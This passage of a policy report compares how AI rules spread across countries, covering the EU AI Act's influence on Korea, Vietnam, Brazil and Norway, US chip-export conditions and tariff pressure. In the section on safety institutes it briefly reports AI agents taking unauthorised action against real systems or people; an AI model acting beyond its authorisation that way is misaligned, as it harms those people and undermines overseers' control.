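The Seoul pledge had less effect in China. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of the sixteen companies that signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared developers' frameworks with the Code's safety measures. It listed a framework for each of five American developers, including Meta and xAI, but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was looking for published frameworks, and a Chinese company may manage risks without publishing one.

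China has at least one framework of this kind. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published one with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, much as Western frameworks use thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The laboratory's researchers had probably read the foreign frameworks and thought the approach sensible. Pressure from the European market is an unlikely explanation, because a research institute has fewer customers to lose than Alibaba.

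Meta updated its own safety framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the EU's Code appeared and in the same month that it refused to sign the Code. Meta was evidently willing to have a safety framework but objected to the EU's version.

Copying a framework has also become easier. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a template that any developer can use for free, with example wording drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter. A developer in Seoul or Toronto that fills it in will adopt a largely European text based on an American idea, perhaps without thinking about EU law.

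Chinese developers now have stronger reasons to adopt practices similar to those in foreign standards, and some of them come from China. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that Beijing published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, which covers AI agents and open-source models. China's internet regulator has also punished apps for failing to label AI-generated content. If Alibaba published a safety framework next year, or labelled its images in Europe, it might be following China's rules.

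### California and New York as the rival explanation

American developers also have legal reasons at home to keep a safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and a developer that breaks it can be fined up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. If the EU repealed the Code, a large American developer that dropped its framework in response would break California law.

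Neither state's law can explain why developers first adopted the frameworks. Anthropic's policy came out more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The RAISE Act may, at most, have influenced preparations in 2026. But both laws make it hard to attribute the frameworks that American developers publish now to Europe's influence.

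Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. It has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law. The company lists its international promises, such as the Seoul commitments, in connection with the voluntary policy. OpenAI similarly keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own purposes and wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match "emerging legal requirements" in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

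OpenAI used one document for both SB 53 and the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues cite research which found that the two laws define the relevant harms differently, so a reader can trace some parts of the document to one law rather than the other.

| What OpenAI's document contains | Likely source |
| --- | --- |
| Severe harm means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | SB 53, which uses almost the same wording |
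| Reporting of "critical safety incidents" | SB 53 |
| Harmful manipulation as a category of risk | The EU's Code |
| Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control | Either law, or OpenAI's older framework |

On this reading, the EU's most visible contribution to the list of risks is harmful manipulation. SB 53 doesn't cover it, and Anthropic's description of its framework for California doesn't mention it. OpenAI has done less about it than about the other categories. It calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no risk levels for manipulation, although it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For OpenAI, European law seems to have added a heading and some early work to a document that California would have required anyway.

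The comparison may underestimate the EU's influence. OpenAI could have changed its tests or security because of the Code without saying so. The EU's maximum fine for a large developer is also far higher than California's, so a manager deciding how much to spend on compliance would probably worry more about the EU's rules.

### Data that would separate the motives

Researchers could start with the Foundation's 96 companies and find out how much each one sells in the EU, whether people there use its systems' output, and whether its European customers write the Act into their contracts. Adoption by a company with none of these ties would be good evidence of free choice, provided its own country didn't require the same thing. Many listed companies give sales by region in their annual reports, but contracts are usually confidential.

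The postponement of the high-risk duties offers a natural experiment. If a company that sells recruitment or credit-scoring tools in Europe stopped preparing when the date moved, it was probably preparing because of the law. If it carried on at the same pace, it may have wanted the results anyway, or it may have decided that stopping and restarting would cost more. A survey that asked about budgets and staff before and after July 2026 would help to distinguish these cases.

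The different thresholds in the two laws help show why a frontier developer adopts a safety measure. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶. A model between the two can fall under the EU's strictest duties but not under California's. Schwab and colleagues use published estimates to place both Mistral AI and Cohere below California's threshold. Cohere is the better test because it is Canadian, so European law is foreign to it. If it trains a model in this range and adds new safety measures, SB 53 can't be the reason.

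The most direct evidence would be a list of the measures that each developer applies to its customers outside Europe. Labels on AI-generated text and close monitoring of users would be the most informative, because a company can limit both to Europe. If OpenAI marks text for users in Ohio as well as Lyon, it has either decided that the marks are worthwhile or found that a single system is cheaper, and its engineers' cost estimates could show which. The AI Office is in the best position to ask, since it already sends developers formal questions. But it can legally demand only the information it needs to check compliance with the Act, which may well exclude what a company does in Ohio.

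## What states have copied from foreign AI laws and institutions

Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI law covers AI across the whole economy and puts extra duties on systems that could do serious harm. But its name for these systems, "high-impact AI", comes from a Canadian bill that never became law, and its rules for the largest systems draw partly on a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces these sources and explains why Korea followed the EU.

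### How to tell copying from coincidence

Similar rules are weak evidence of copying, since governments with the same problem may arrive at them separately. A shared detail that drafters were unlikely to choose independently is better evidence. Korea's rules for the largest systems start at 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. This fits Park's account of where the provision came from.

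Even when two rules match exactly, one may not be a copy of the other. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, requires them to report serious problems with generative AI within 72 hours. The GDPR gives companies the same 72 hours to report a data breach, and Brazil already had a similar privacy law. The Council may have copied the number or simply thought three days was reasonable.

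Dates can rule out some explanations. Korea's government put an AI law on its official agenda in December 2019, before the European Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021. The European draft can't explain why Korea decided to legislate, but it could still have shaped the law.

The best evidence of copying is a record of what the drafters read and whose advice they took, and Korea's record is unusually good. Park recalls that the science ministry asked experts about the European Commission's draft AI Act as soon as it appeared, and that he advised against following it. In 2026 the ministry named the AI Act as one of three sources for its guideline on high-impact systems, along with NIST's risk framework and a Korean guideline. It also said it would revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU published its template, so that the two would work together.

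A record like this shows that Korea copied, but it doesn't show why.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed survey of what governments have written. It covers twenty "AI middle powers", meaning places with no frontier developer of their own but some influence over how people use other countries' models. The twenty include the EU, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Peru, but not Vietnam.

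Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidelines, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas. They also recorded when a complete search of an area found nothing, and outside experts checked the results. The researchers ended up with 101 documents and 382 provisions.

| Area | What the provisions require |
| --- | --- |
| Assessing large-scale risks | 46% give the task to a public authority; fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
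| Testing models or checking claims about them | 136 provisions, of which six are binding; 90 allow or require self-assessment |
| Prohibitions, and watching for breaches | 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern uses and 24 concern capabilities; 56% don't say who would notice a breach |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. This is limited evidence of broad agreement, because the sixteen include the EU itself and Chile, whose provisions are all in a bill that had not passed. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and Korea eight, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. None of the British provisions puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

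Schwab and colleagues also state that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of Korea's law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), however, describes outside certification in Korea as optional. Another article of the law requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of systems above the computing threshold and to send the results to the science minister. It seems that Korea requires some risk assessment from the largest developers, and that only EU law specifically requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

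The mapping by Schwab and colleagues records what provisions require but not where drafters got them, so it can't measure borrowing directly. Its categories also come partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they might under categories drawn up elsewhere. It still offers a clue about borrowing, because it found that other jurisdictions had taken up the Act's idea of high-risk uses but that none had adopted its separate classification of general-purpose models by name. Of those jurisdictions, only Korea uses a computing threshold, as the Act does.

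States may prefer rules on uses for reasons that have little to do with Europe. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the mapping existed before they worked on AI. A financial regulator already supervises the banks that use AI models but has no authority over a developer in California, so it would probably start with the banks whether or not the EU had passed a law.

### Korea's law before and after the ministry's rules

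Korea's AI Framework Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies in full, while the EU's high-risk duties are still on hold. The table compares the Korean law with the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and Brazil's bill.

| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam | Brazil (bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk classes | Banned, high-risk and limited-risk uses; general-purpose models separately | High-impact, generative and very large systems | High, medium and low | Excessive, high and lower |
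| Banned practices | Yes | None | Yes, but not as a risk class | Yes |
| Who has duties | Different duties for providers, distributors and deployers | One category of "AI business operator" | Developers, providers and deployers separately | Providers, among others |
| Checks before use | Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider | The operator decides whether its system is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm | The provider classifies its system and notifies the ministry | The provider must assess risks |
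| Status | Applies in stages | In force since January 2026 | In force since March 2026 | Not passed by the end of July 2026 |

(A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer.)

Park gives two main reasons why Korea chose the European model. First, the science ministry wanted a law quickly, and a law covering every industry would extend its authority over a technology that other ministries also wanted to regulate. Second, the ministry needed the support of citizens' groups and progressive legislators, who wanted strong protection for fundamental rights. It gave each side something by combining support for industry with regulation in one bill. An earlier version had failed after the citizens' groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later.

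Park is a scholar, but he also opposed the European approach from the start and later helped write the proposals for changing the law. The votes, drafts and guidelines he cites are public, but his account of the ministry's motives depends more on his judgement.

If he is right, none of the four usual explanations for policy diffusion fits very well. The ministry can't have learned from the AI Act's results, because there were none, and nobody in Brussels threatened Korea. The ministry used a foreign model to win an argument at home. Korea's adoption was voluntary when judged by the consequences of refusing, though the ministry had domestic opponents to satisfy.

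South Korea's AI law was always milder than the EU law it copied. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's. Operators of high-impact systems need only "endeavor" to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The ministry in charge also announced a one-year grace period, in which it would investigate only serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses.

By the time the law passed, the ministry was worried that it would burden the whole economy and duplicate other laws. The ministry wrote guidelines that changed who has to protect whom, rather than asking parliament to amend the Act.

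Park uses a hiring tool to explain the change. Company A develops the tool, B resells it, C uses it to choose among job applicants, and D is one of those applicants. Under the EU's Act, A and C have duties that protect D. The Korean Act doesn't clearly separate these roles and mostly protects "users". The ministry decided that C is a user, so A and B must protect C, and D gets much less protection. The guidelines recommend considering people like D, but Park finds that the only basis for this in the Act is the impact assessment. That assessment falls to A or B, who may never meet an applicant and have to imagine how employers will use the tool.

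The ministry also narrowed the high-impact category. Hiring systems, for instance, count only if they are fully automated, so an employer that has a person review the results may fall outside it. According to the ministry, few current uses of AI qualify apart from cars that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The ministry hardly changed the rules for the largest systems, perhaps because they affect so few companies. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote, so in practice these rules were aimed at a few American developers.

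Judged by the statutes alone, Korea's law looks fairly close to the EU's, but under the guidelines it protects employers from software suppliers. Korea's presidential AI council has told the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect affected people and separate the duties of developers, distributors and deployers, which would bring the law closer to the EU's again. Courts could move it in that direction before it is amended, since the guidelines don't bind them.

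### Vietnam, Brazil and Japan

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* finds substantial European influence in the law's risk classes, ban on manipulative AI and transparency duties. The evidence is weaker than for Korea because it rests on resemblance, and some of the shared principles also appear in the OECD's work.

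Vietnam's AI law adds a good deal that isn't in the EU's Act. It creates a national AI fund, allows exemptions for start-ups, and gives companies vouchers for computing power, data and Vietnamese language models. MediaLaws contrasts Vietnam's system, in which providers classify their own products, with the outside assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems. But most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will also assess themselves, so the difference is smaller than this suggests.

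A bigger difference is that Vietnam's law lets the executive decide much of what it means. Seventeen of its 35 articles leave details to the government, and the prime minister can change the list of high-risk systems. The law also has broad prohibitions, such as one on violating "lawful rights and interests", which officials could interpret widely. In both Korea and Vietnam, the European-looking text leaves much of the important content to ministries.

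MediaLaws attributes the borrowing mainly to economic ambition. A formal law makes Vietnam more predictable for foreign investors and more credible as a partner in its trade agreement with the EU, while the exemptions and subsidies help local companies. Vietnam's leaders have also said that they want to help shape international law. These motives are plausible, but the article infers most of them from Vietnam's general policies. It doesn't report that the EU made trade depend on an AI law, so the available evidence suggests that Vietnam chose to borrow.

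Brazil's bill, introduced in 2023, is closer to the EU's AI Act. Its drafters wanted stronger protection for fundamental rights than the Act offers, but CEPA reports that pressure from industry had already weakened some of the high-risk rules. Like the EU, the bill would make providers report serious incidents, but it leaves the deadline to other authorities, whereas the EU sets deadlines based on how serious the incident is.

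While the bill waited, other Brazilian institutions made binding rules. All 18 of Brazil's binding provisions in the mapping come from three documents on courts, elections and crime. The rules on courts alone cover all four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, and require audits of the courts' impact assessments. The bill is the part of Brazil's AI law that looks most European, but it isn't binding yet, so the only binding rules are those that grew out of the ordinary work of judges and election officials.

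Japan copied little of the EU AI Act. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and relies on government guidance and international norms instead of penalties. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law.

Companies in Japan still can't ignore them. Under a 2026 guideline, ministries should check generative AI before they buy it and again after a major update, so suppliers that refuse would lose government business. An expert the researchers interviewed also said Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's own administrative habits may therefore produce some of the conduct that the EU requires by law, but nothing in the evidence suggests that Japan learned those habits from Europe.

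### Few imitators

CEPA concluded that the AI Act had inspired few other countries. Peru had passed two similar laws, Canada and Brazil were drafting their own, and Korea had borrowed the EU's language without its heavier requirements. Most of the other countries it looked at preferred voluntary rules or changes to existing laws.

| Country | CEPA's description | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
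| Canada | Drafting a similar law | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Brazil | Senate had approved a bill | Still before the lower house at the end of July |
| Peru | Two laws that echo the EU's, with weak oversight | Detailed rules in force since January |
| South Korea | A lighter law with European terms | In force since January, with a grace period |
| Switzerland | Rejected the EU's approach | Government planned a bill to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention |

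CEPA's Canadian example was already out of date when it was published. CEPA discusses the Trump administration's policies, and the Canadian bill had lapsed two weeks before that administration took office. Dropping Canada shortens an already short list of imitators, though Vietnam, which CEPA didn't count, can be added. CEPA also mentions that Norway is putting the Act into its own law, but a treaty obliges Norway to do so, which makes this little evidence of the Act's appeal.

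An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's bill closely followed the AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society all opposed the bill at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, and two Chilean experts expected it not to advance in its present form. Kenya and Nigeria also have bills that would place strict duties on providers, but neither had passed by the end of July.

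CEPA's conclusion still holds for laws in force. Many governments now discuss the same problems as the EU, but few have enacted laws like the EU's. Korea, Vietnam and Peru are the clearest cases outside Europe, and Korea and Vietnam changed the model a great deal. The mapping's finding that sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three areas doesn't contradict this, because the mapping also counts voluntary guidelines, strategies and bills, whatever their origin.

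CEPA gives three explanations. The Act is complicated enough to confuse EU lawyers, it appeared before international bodies had finished their own work, and it makes companies pay for documents and assessments before they sell anything. The Korean and Vietnamese laws fit the first and third explanations, since both countries kept the Act's general structure but made it simpler or cheaper to follow. Chile fits less well, because compliance costs can explain why companies opposed its bill but probably not why academics and civil society did.

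Experts who reviewed Switzerland's entry in the mapping attributed its lack of rules to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to follow the Act anyway, so Switzerland gets some of the benefit without passing a similar law. If other governments reason the same way, the Act's success in binding foreign companies could make them less likely to copy it.

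### How safety institutes spread

AI safety institutes have spread more easily than the AI Act. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. It also runs "human uplift" tests, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it, for example when planning a biological attack. The institute has no statutory powers and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

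Schwab and colleagues found safety or evaluation institutes in nine other countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Like Britain's, each is a public body that studies or measures advanced AI but can't make a developer change a model. The EU's AI Office can, but it was set up to enforce a law and isn't a copy of the British institute.

The copied institutes aren't identical. Korea wrote its institute into the AI Framework Act, and the ministry assigned it to draft the guideline on safety duties for the largest systems. The institute has no enforcement powers, but its technical work can affect what the law requires of companies. Canada divides the work between a body that runs academic research programmes and another that does research for the government. In its 2026 AI strategy, Canada promises to expand the institute, now called the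 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute.

Human uplift tests, a British practice, appear in only two of the documents mapped, the British institute's description of its methods and the EU's Code of Practice. Other institutes may run these tests without saying so in an official document.

These countries probably borrowed from Britain, since its institute came first and several others took a similar name. Their lack of powers is weaker evidence, because a government that had never heard of the British institute might also start with a small research body, the easiest kind to create.

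This ease also explains why nobody had to compel governments to set up institutes. A government can create one from its own budget, without passing a law, and companies have little reason to fight a body that can't order them to do anything. The government also gains expertise straight away, even if no other country does the same, so it avoids the dilemma developers face over expensive tests. Joining the institutes' international network is another attraction. A government that refused would have lost at most some standing among its peers.

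An AI safety institute's lack of power over developers matters once it finds a problem. In July 2026 the British institute reported nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. It could publish this and warn the developers, but it couldn't make them change anything. Giving it that power would take an Act of Parliament, and companies would then have a reason to resist. Other governments have copied the easy part of the model, an institute without such powers, but this is little evidence of whether they would freely copy one that had them.

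### Evidence that would show how much the EU mattered

Researchers could compare each foreign bill with the version of the AI Act that was current when the bill was written. The Act changed a lot between the Commission's 2021 draft and the final 2024 text. If a foreign bill contains a phrase from the 2021 draft that the EU later removed, its drafters almost certainly consulted that draft.

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues is a good starting point because it records the exact wording of every provision. Researchers could add the likely source of each provision and note whether the evidence is a drafting record, a distinctive phrase or only a general resemblance. Interviews would help establish motives, but the team interviewed experts for only three countries (Canada, Chile and Japan) and relied on written checks for the rest.

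Changes in EU law are another way to test whether other states are following the EU. If legislators in Brazil or Kenya now delay their own duties for high-risk AI and cite the EU's reasons for its postponement, they are still following the EU. Korea's promise to revise its impact assessments is even easier to check, since anyone will be able to compare Korea's guideline before and after the EU publishes its template.

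It is harder to find out what these countries would have done without the AI Act. Korea would probably have passed some AI law, given its plans in 2019, and might have borrowed more from Canada's bill. A larger and more random sample of countries could show whether those that trade more with the EU copy more of its law, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected of smaller states. But Switzerland trades heavily with the EU and copied nothing, apparently because the Act already applied to its exporters. A study would therefore have to measure separately how much a country trades with the EU and how many of its companies the Act already binds.

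## When states are pressed to adopt or drop AI rules

Switzerland and Norway are both outside the EU and export a lot to it, but only Norway has to put the AI Act into its own law. This is because Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein continually adopt the laws of the EU's single market under the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. They must do this to take part in that market, according to the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*.

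### A treaty that obliges Norway

Before an EU law takes effect in Norway, a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement, Norway's parliament approves that decision if it requires new legislation or money, and Norway writes the law into its own statutes. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces the responsible ministry's assessment of the AI Act, last updated in December 2024. Norway must adopt the text as it stands and can negotiate only "adaptation texts", which adjust how a law works in the EEA.

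The AI Act needs several adaptations before it can apply in Norway. Policing, criminal justice and border control are outside the EEA Agreement, so the ministry assumed that the Act's rules on them would not carry over. The Act also gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and that wording would have to change before an EU body could exercise the power in Norway. The issue is mainly one of principle, because Norway has few or no companies that provide such models, as Europalov notes.

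Norway was also willing to adopt the EU's AI Act. The Commission had not marked its draft as relevant to the EEA, but the EU's member governments did in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group agreed with them a year later. The ministry found the Act acceptable and wanted to implement it quickly so that Norwegian companies would face the same rules as their EU competitors.

Norway has been slow to adopt the EU's AI Act through the EEA treaty. *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026) reports that the government meant its AI law to take effect in late summer 2026, but now hopes to put a bill before parliament in spring 2027, and even that depends on talks with the EU. The EU then changed the Act, so Norway opened a second consultation on 30 October, as *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports. Norwegian exporters have come under the rules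 sooner because they sell in the EU market. When the transparency duties began to apply in the EU in August 2026, they covered a Norwegian chatbot company with customers in Sweden, but not one with only Norwegian customers.

If a state's refusal keeps the joint committee from agreeing on a law, the EEA Agreement provides for suspending the part of the agreement that the law affects. Once a law is in the agreement, the EFTA Surveillance Authority can take any of the three countries to court for not complying with it. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2026) recently sent Iceland a formal warning over a regulation on veterinary documents.

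But states can hold out for a long time before the first penalty. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 EU legal acts awaiting incorporation in April. Its list of unresolved issues includes the EU's 2003 regulation on genetically modified food, yet the three countries have kept their market access. The AI Act isn't on the list of unresolved issues, which suggests that Norway's delay is due to slow administration rather than resistance.

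Norway's parliament also moved ahead of the EU by banning AI-generated sexual images of people who haven't consented, months before the EU's similar ban took effect in December 2026. The bill's sponsor said Norway couldn't wait for European rules, according to RMF24's *Norwedzy mówią "dość" krzywdzącym treściom AI. Jest nowe prawo*. A state obliged by treaty to copy most of a law can still choose freely on matters the law doesn't yet cover.

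### Countries that want to join the EU

Candidates for EU membership face a larger demand. To join, they must align their laws with 35 negotiation chapters, as Kyiv Post's *Four Enlargement Hopefuls Show Progress on EU Membership Bid* explains.

The AI Act fits this procedure badly. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, so a candidate can pass one early and show it to the EU. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but only from the day a country joins. SHARE Foundation's *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (2026) points out that the EU designed its negotiation chapters when directives dominated, and has no established model for laws like this one. If Albania copied the whole Act now, the EU's text would replace the copy on accession day. Albania would get more lasting value from a regulator with trained inspectors.

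The EU candidates have so far mostly made plans. In November 2025, Albania, Moldova, Serbia and Ukraine had AI strategies but no AI legislation (Euronews, 2025). Officials from six Western Balkan governments held a first working group on AI in Podgorica in May 2026 (Regional Cooperation Council, *Western Balkans Six launch structured regional dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kosovo, which has applied for membership, has planned in more detail. The *EU AI Act Readiness Assessment* (Office of the Prime Minister, 2026) compares the Act's chapters with an existing Kosovan law and proposes tasks for the privacy agency and the ministry for digitalisation.

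Montenegro is probably the first real test. It wants to finish negotiations with the EU by the end of 2026 and join by 2028, according to CWBS's *Western Balkans Overview June 21, 2026* (2026). If it keeps to that timetable, most of the EU AI Act will apply there from the day it joins, including the duties on recruitment and credit-scoring systems.

It is hard to tell how much the threat of exclusion has achieved. A candidate that refuses the Act can't join the EU, but one that prepares late loses little today, and AI is a small part of the 35 negotiating chapters. The EU probably wouldn't turn away a country that had reformed its courts just because its AI regulator was short of staff. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Albania* describes the Act as the country's "de facto reference model" for future rules. That could reflect Albania's bid to join the EU, or just the lack of another detailed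 model nearby.

The EU justifies both arrangements by arguing that a single market needs the same rules everywhere and that no country has to join it. SHARE Foundation adds that digital law increasingly supports the rule of law and democratic resilience, which matter more where institutions are weak. The main objection is the lack of a vote, and Teige stresses that Norway had none when the EU adopted the Act. Albania would get a vote on later changes once it joined, but Norway has decided to stay outside the EU, so it will keep adopting laws that it can comment on but not vote on.

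### American chips and their conditions

The United States has a different source of power over other states, because American companies design most of the chips that train and run advanced AI. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which would have made access to these chips depend on where the buyer was.

Buyers in eighteen close allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Nearly everyone else got a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company could build larger data centres if it obtained a special authorisation, which came with these kinds of conditions:

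| Condition | What it protected |
| --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity, physical security and staff checks at data centres | Chips, and any model weights stored there |
| Records and reports on where the chips were | Against resale to China |
| Ceilings on the share of a company's computing power in any one country outside the allied group | The American and allied lead in computing |

The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to most countries. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted those whose weights were already public.

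These conditions would have spread a standard for protecting AI from theft and diversion, which is part of safety, but none of them covered how safely a model behaves. They didn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A data centre operator in Malaysia could have met them all with guards, encryption and careful records, then used its chips to run a model that helped people make weapons.

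In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so it never had its main effect. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Governments in that tier had made a similar complaint. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of close allies, and two European commissioners objected that this divided the single market. The reversal also shows that this kind of pressure has a limit, because a supplier that asks for too much loses sales and may send its customers to a Chinese competitor.

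The administration then negotiated country by country. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security regulations with America's, including protections against the diversion of American technology, as part of a deal for a very large data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it also set terms for selling an older chip, the H200, to China, including independent testing in the United States, a cap tied to American sales, and checks on the buyers. Like the diffusion rule, the published terms mainly governed who got the chips and where they went.

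G42 offers the clearest evidence that such conditions change behaviour, because the company gave the American demand as its reason for changing, rather than merely changing after the demand was made. Its chief executive said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not stay close to both American and Chinese partners. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported.

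G42 released its frontier safety framework a month after the diffusion rule came out. No published American condition required the framework, but G42 depended on chip licences and so had an extra reason to look responsible. Its choice may therefore have been less free than that of Naver, whose home country was on the list of close allies.

American officials of both parties have said chip controls are needed to stay ahead of China and keep powerful technology from its armed forces. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by a Brussels think tank, argues that the federal government now uses competition with China to justify asserting influence over the whole AI industry, which brings its policy closer to China's. The study describes countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore as structurally constrained, because most of the private companies with power over AI are foreign.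 Such a government can refuse an American condition, but it can't quickly find the same chips elsewhere.

### Tariff threats against digital rules

The United States has also pressed other governments to drop rules. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that his administration considered unfair to American technology companies. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, published the following month, took one of his early actions as a sign that Washington wanted to push back against the EU's approach. In August 2025 he went further, threatening tariffs and chip restrictions against countries that had digital taxes or digital market rules.

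A company can avoid a market rule by leaving the market, but a threatened tariff can target people who have nothing to do with AI. A tariff on German cars, for example, would give carmakers a reason to lobby against Europe's digital laws.

Four cases from 2025 had different results.

| Government | Demand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, June | Drop a digital services tax | Canada dropped it two days after Trump broke off trade talks |
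| EU, August | Address "unjustified digital trade barriers" | The EU ruled out network usage fees; the joint statement doesn't mention the AI Act |
| Malaysia, October | Don't make access to source code a condition of doing business, among other terms | Malaysia signed the agreement |
| South Korea, November | Don't discriminate against American companies in digital rules | Korea promised this in general terms; its AI law took effect two months later |

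(Network usage fees are charges that large online services would pay to telecoms companies for carrying their traffic.)

Canada is the only one of the four where a threat clearly led the government to drop an existing measure, in this case a tax. A tax is a good target for this kind of pressure because a government can cancel it in a day, and the American companies that would have paid it know exactly how much they save. An AI law is a harder target because it has many parts, and domestic groups that want some of them will defend it.

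The EU's joint statement with the United States is a political commitment, not a treaty, and the word "unjustified" leaves the two sides free to disagree about which rules it covers. The statement is much more specific about chips. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with America's, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement therefore gives the United States more on protecting chips than on weakening the AI Act.

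Malaysia's clause could affect AI safety more directly. Suppose Malaysia wanted inspectors to read the code of a medical AI system before hospitals could buy it. An American supplier might argue that the agreement forbids this, and whether it does would depend on the exceptions. Malaysia had no such AI law when it signed, so the clause may restrict a future choice without having changed any existing rule.

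Korea's case shows how easily a request can be mistaken for the cause of a policy change. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, asked Korea to add a grace period before fines, remove the computing threshold and drop compulsory AI labels. It also objected to the revenue and user thresholds that decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Korea introduced a grace period but kept the computing threshold. Korean companies had their own reasons to want more time, and ITIF is not the American government. Its request is evidence of what some American critics wanted, but little evidence of why the ministry acted.

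The Trump administration justifies its pressure by arguing that foreign digital rules mostly hit American companies and amount to a hidden tax on them. European officials answer that their laws apply to every company that sells in Europe, and that regulating their own market is a sovereign right. Both can be true, because a neutral rule for the largest AI developers will mostly affect American companies as long as the largest developers are American. CERRE's study, which had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others, advises the EU not to respond by building its own digital empire. It recommends a common approach with the middle powers that combines less direct state control with stronger enforcement of competition law.

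### Saying no at the United Nations

At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected pre-emptive regulation, repeating an earlier American position. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year before that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

The United States mainly refused to join common AI rules itself. In its speeches to other governments, it announced no specific penalty for countries that adopted them, and those countries could still go ahead. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

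A scientific panel can work without American approval, but common rules for frontier developers would have much less force without it, because most of those developers are in the United States. Washington can therefore effectively block some standards without threatening anyone. Defenders of Washington's refusal see it as protecting innovation and national sovereignty. But it leaves countries such as Australia dependent on rules that Washington may decide not to make.

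### Why the EU postponed its own rules

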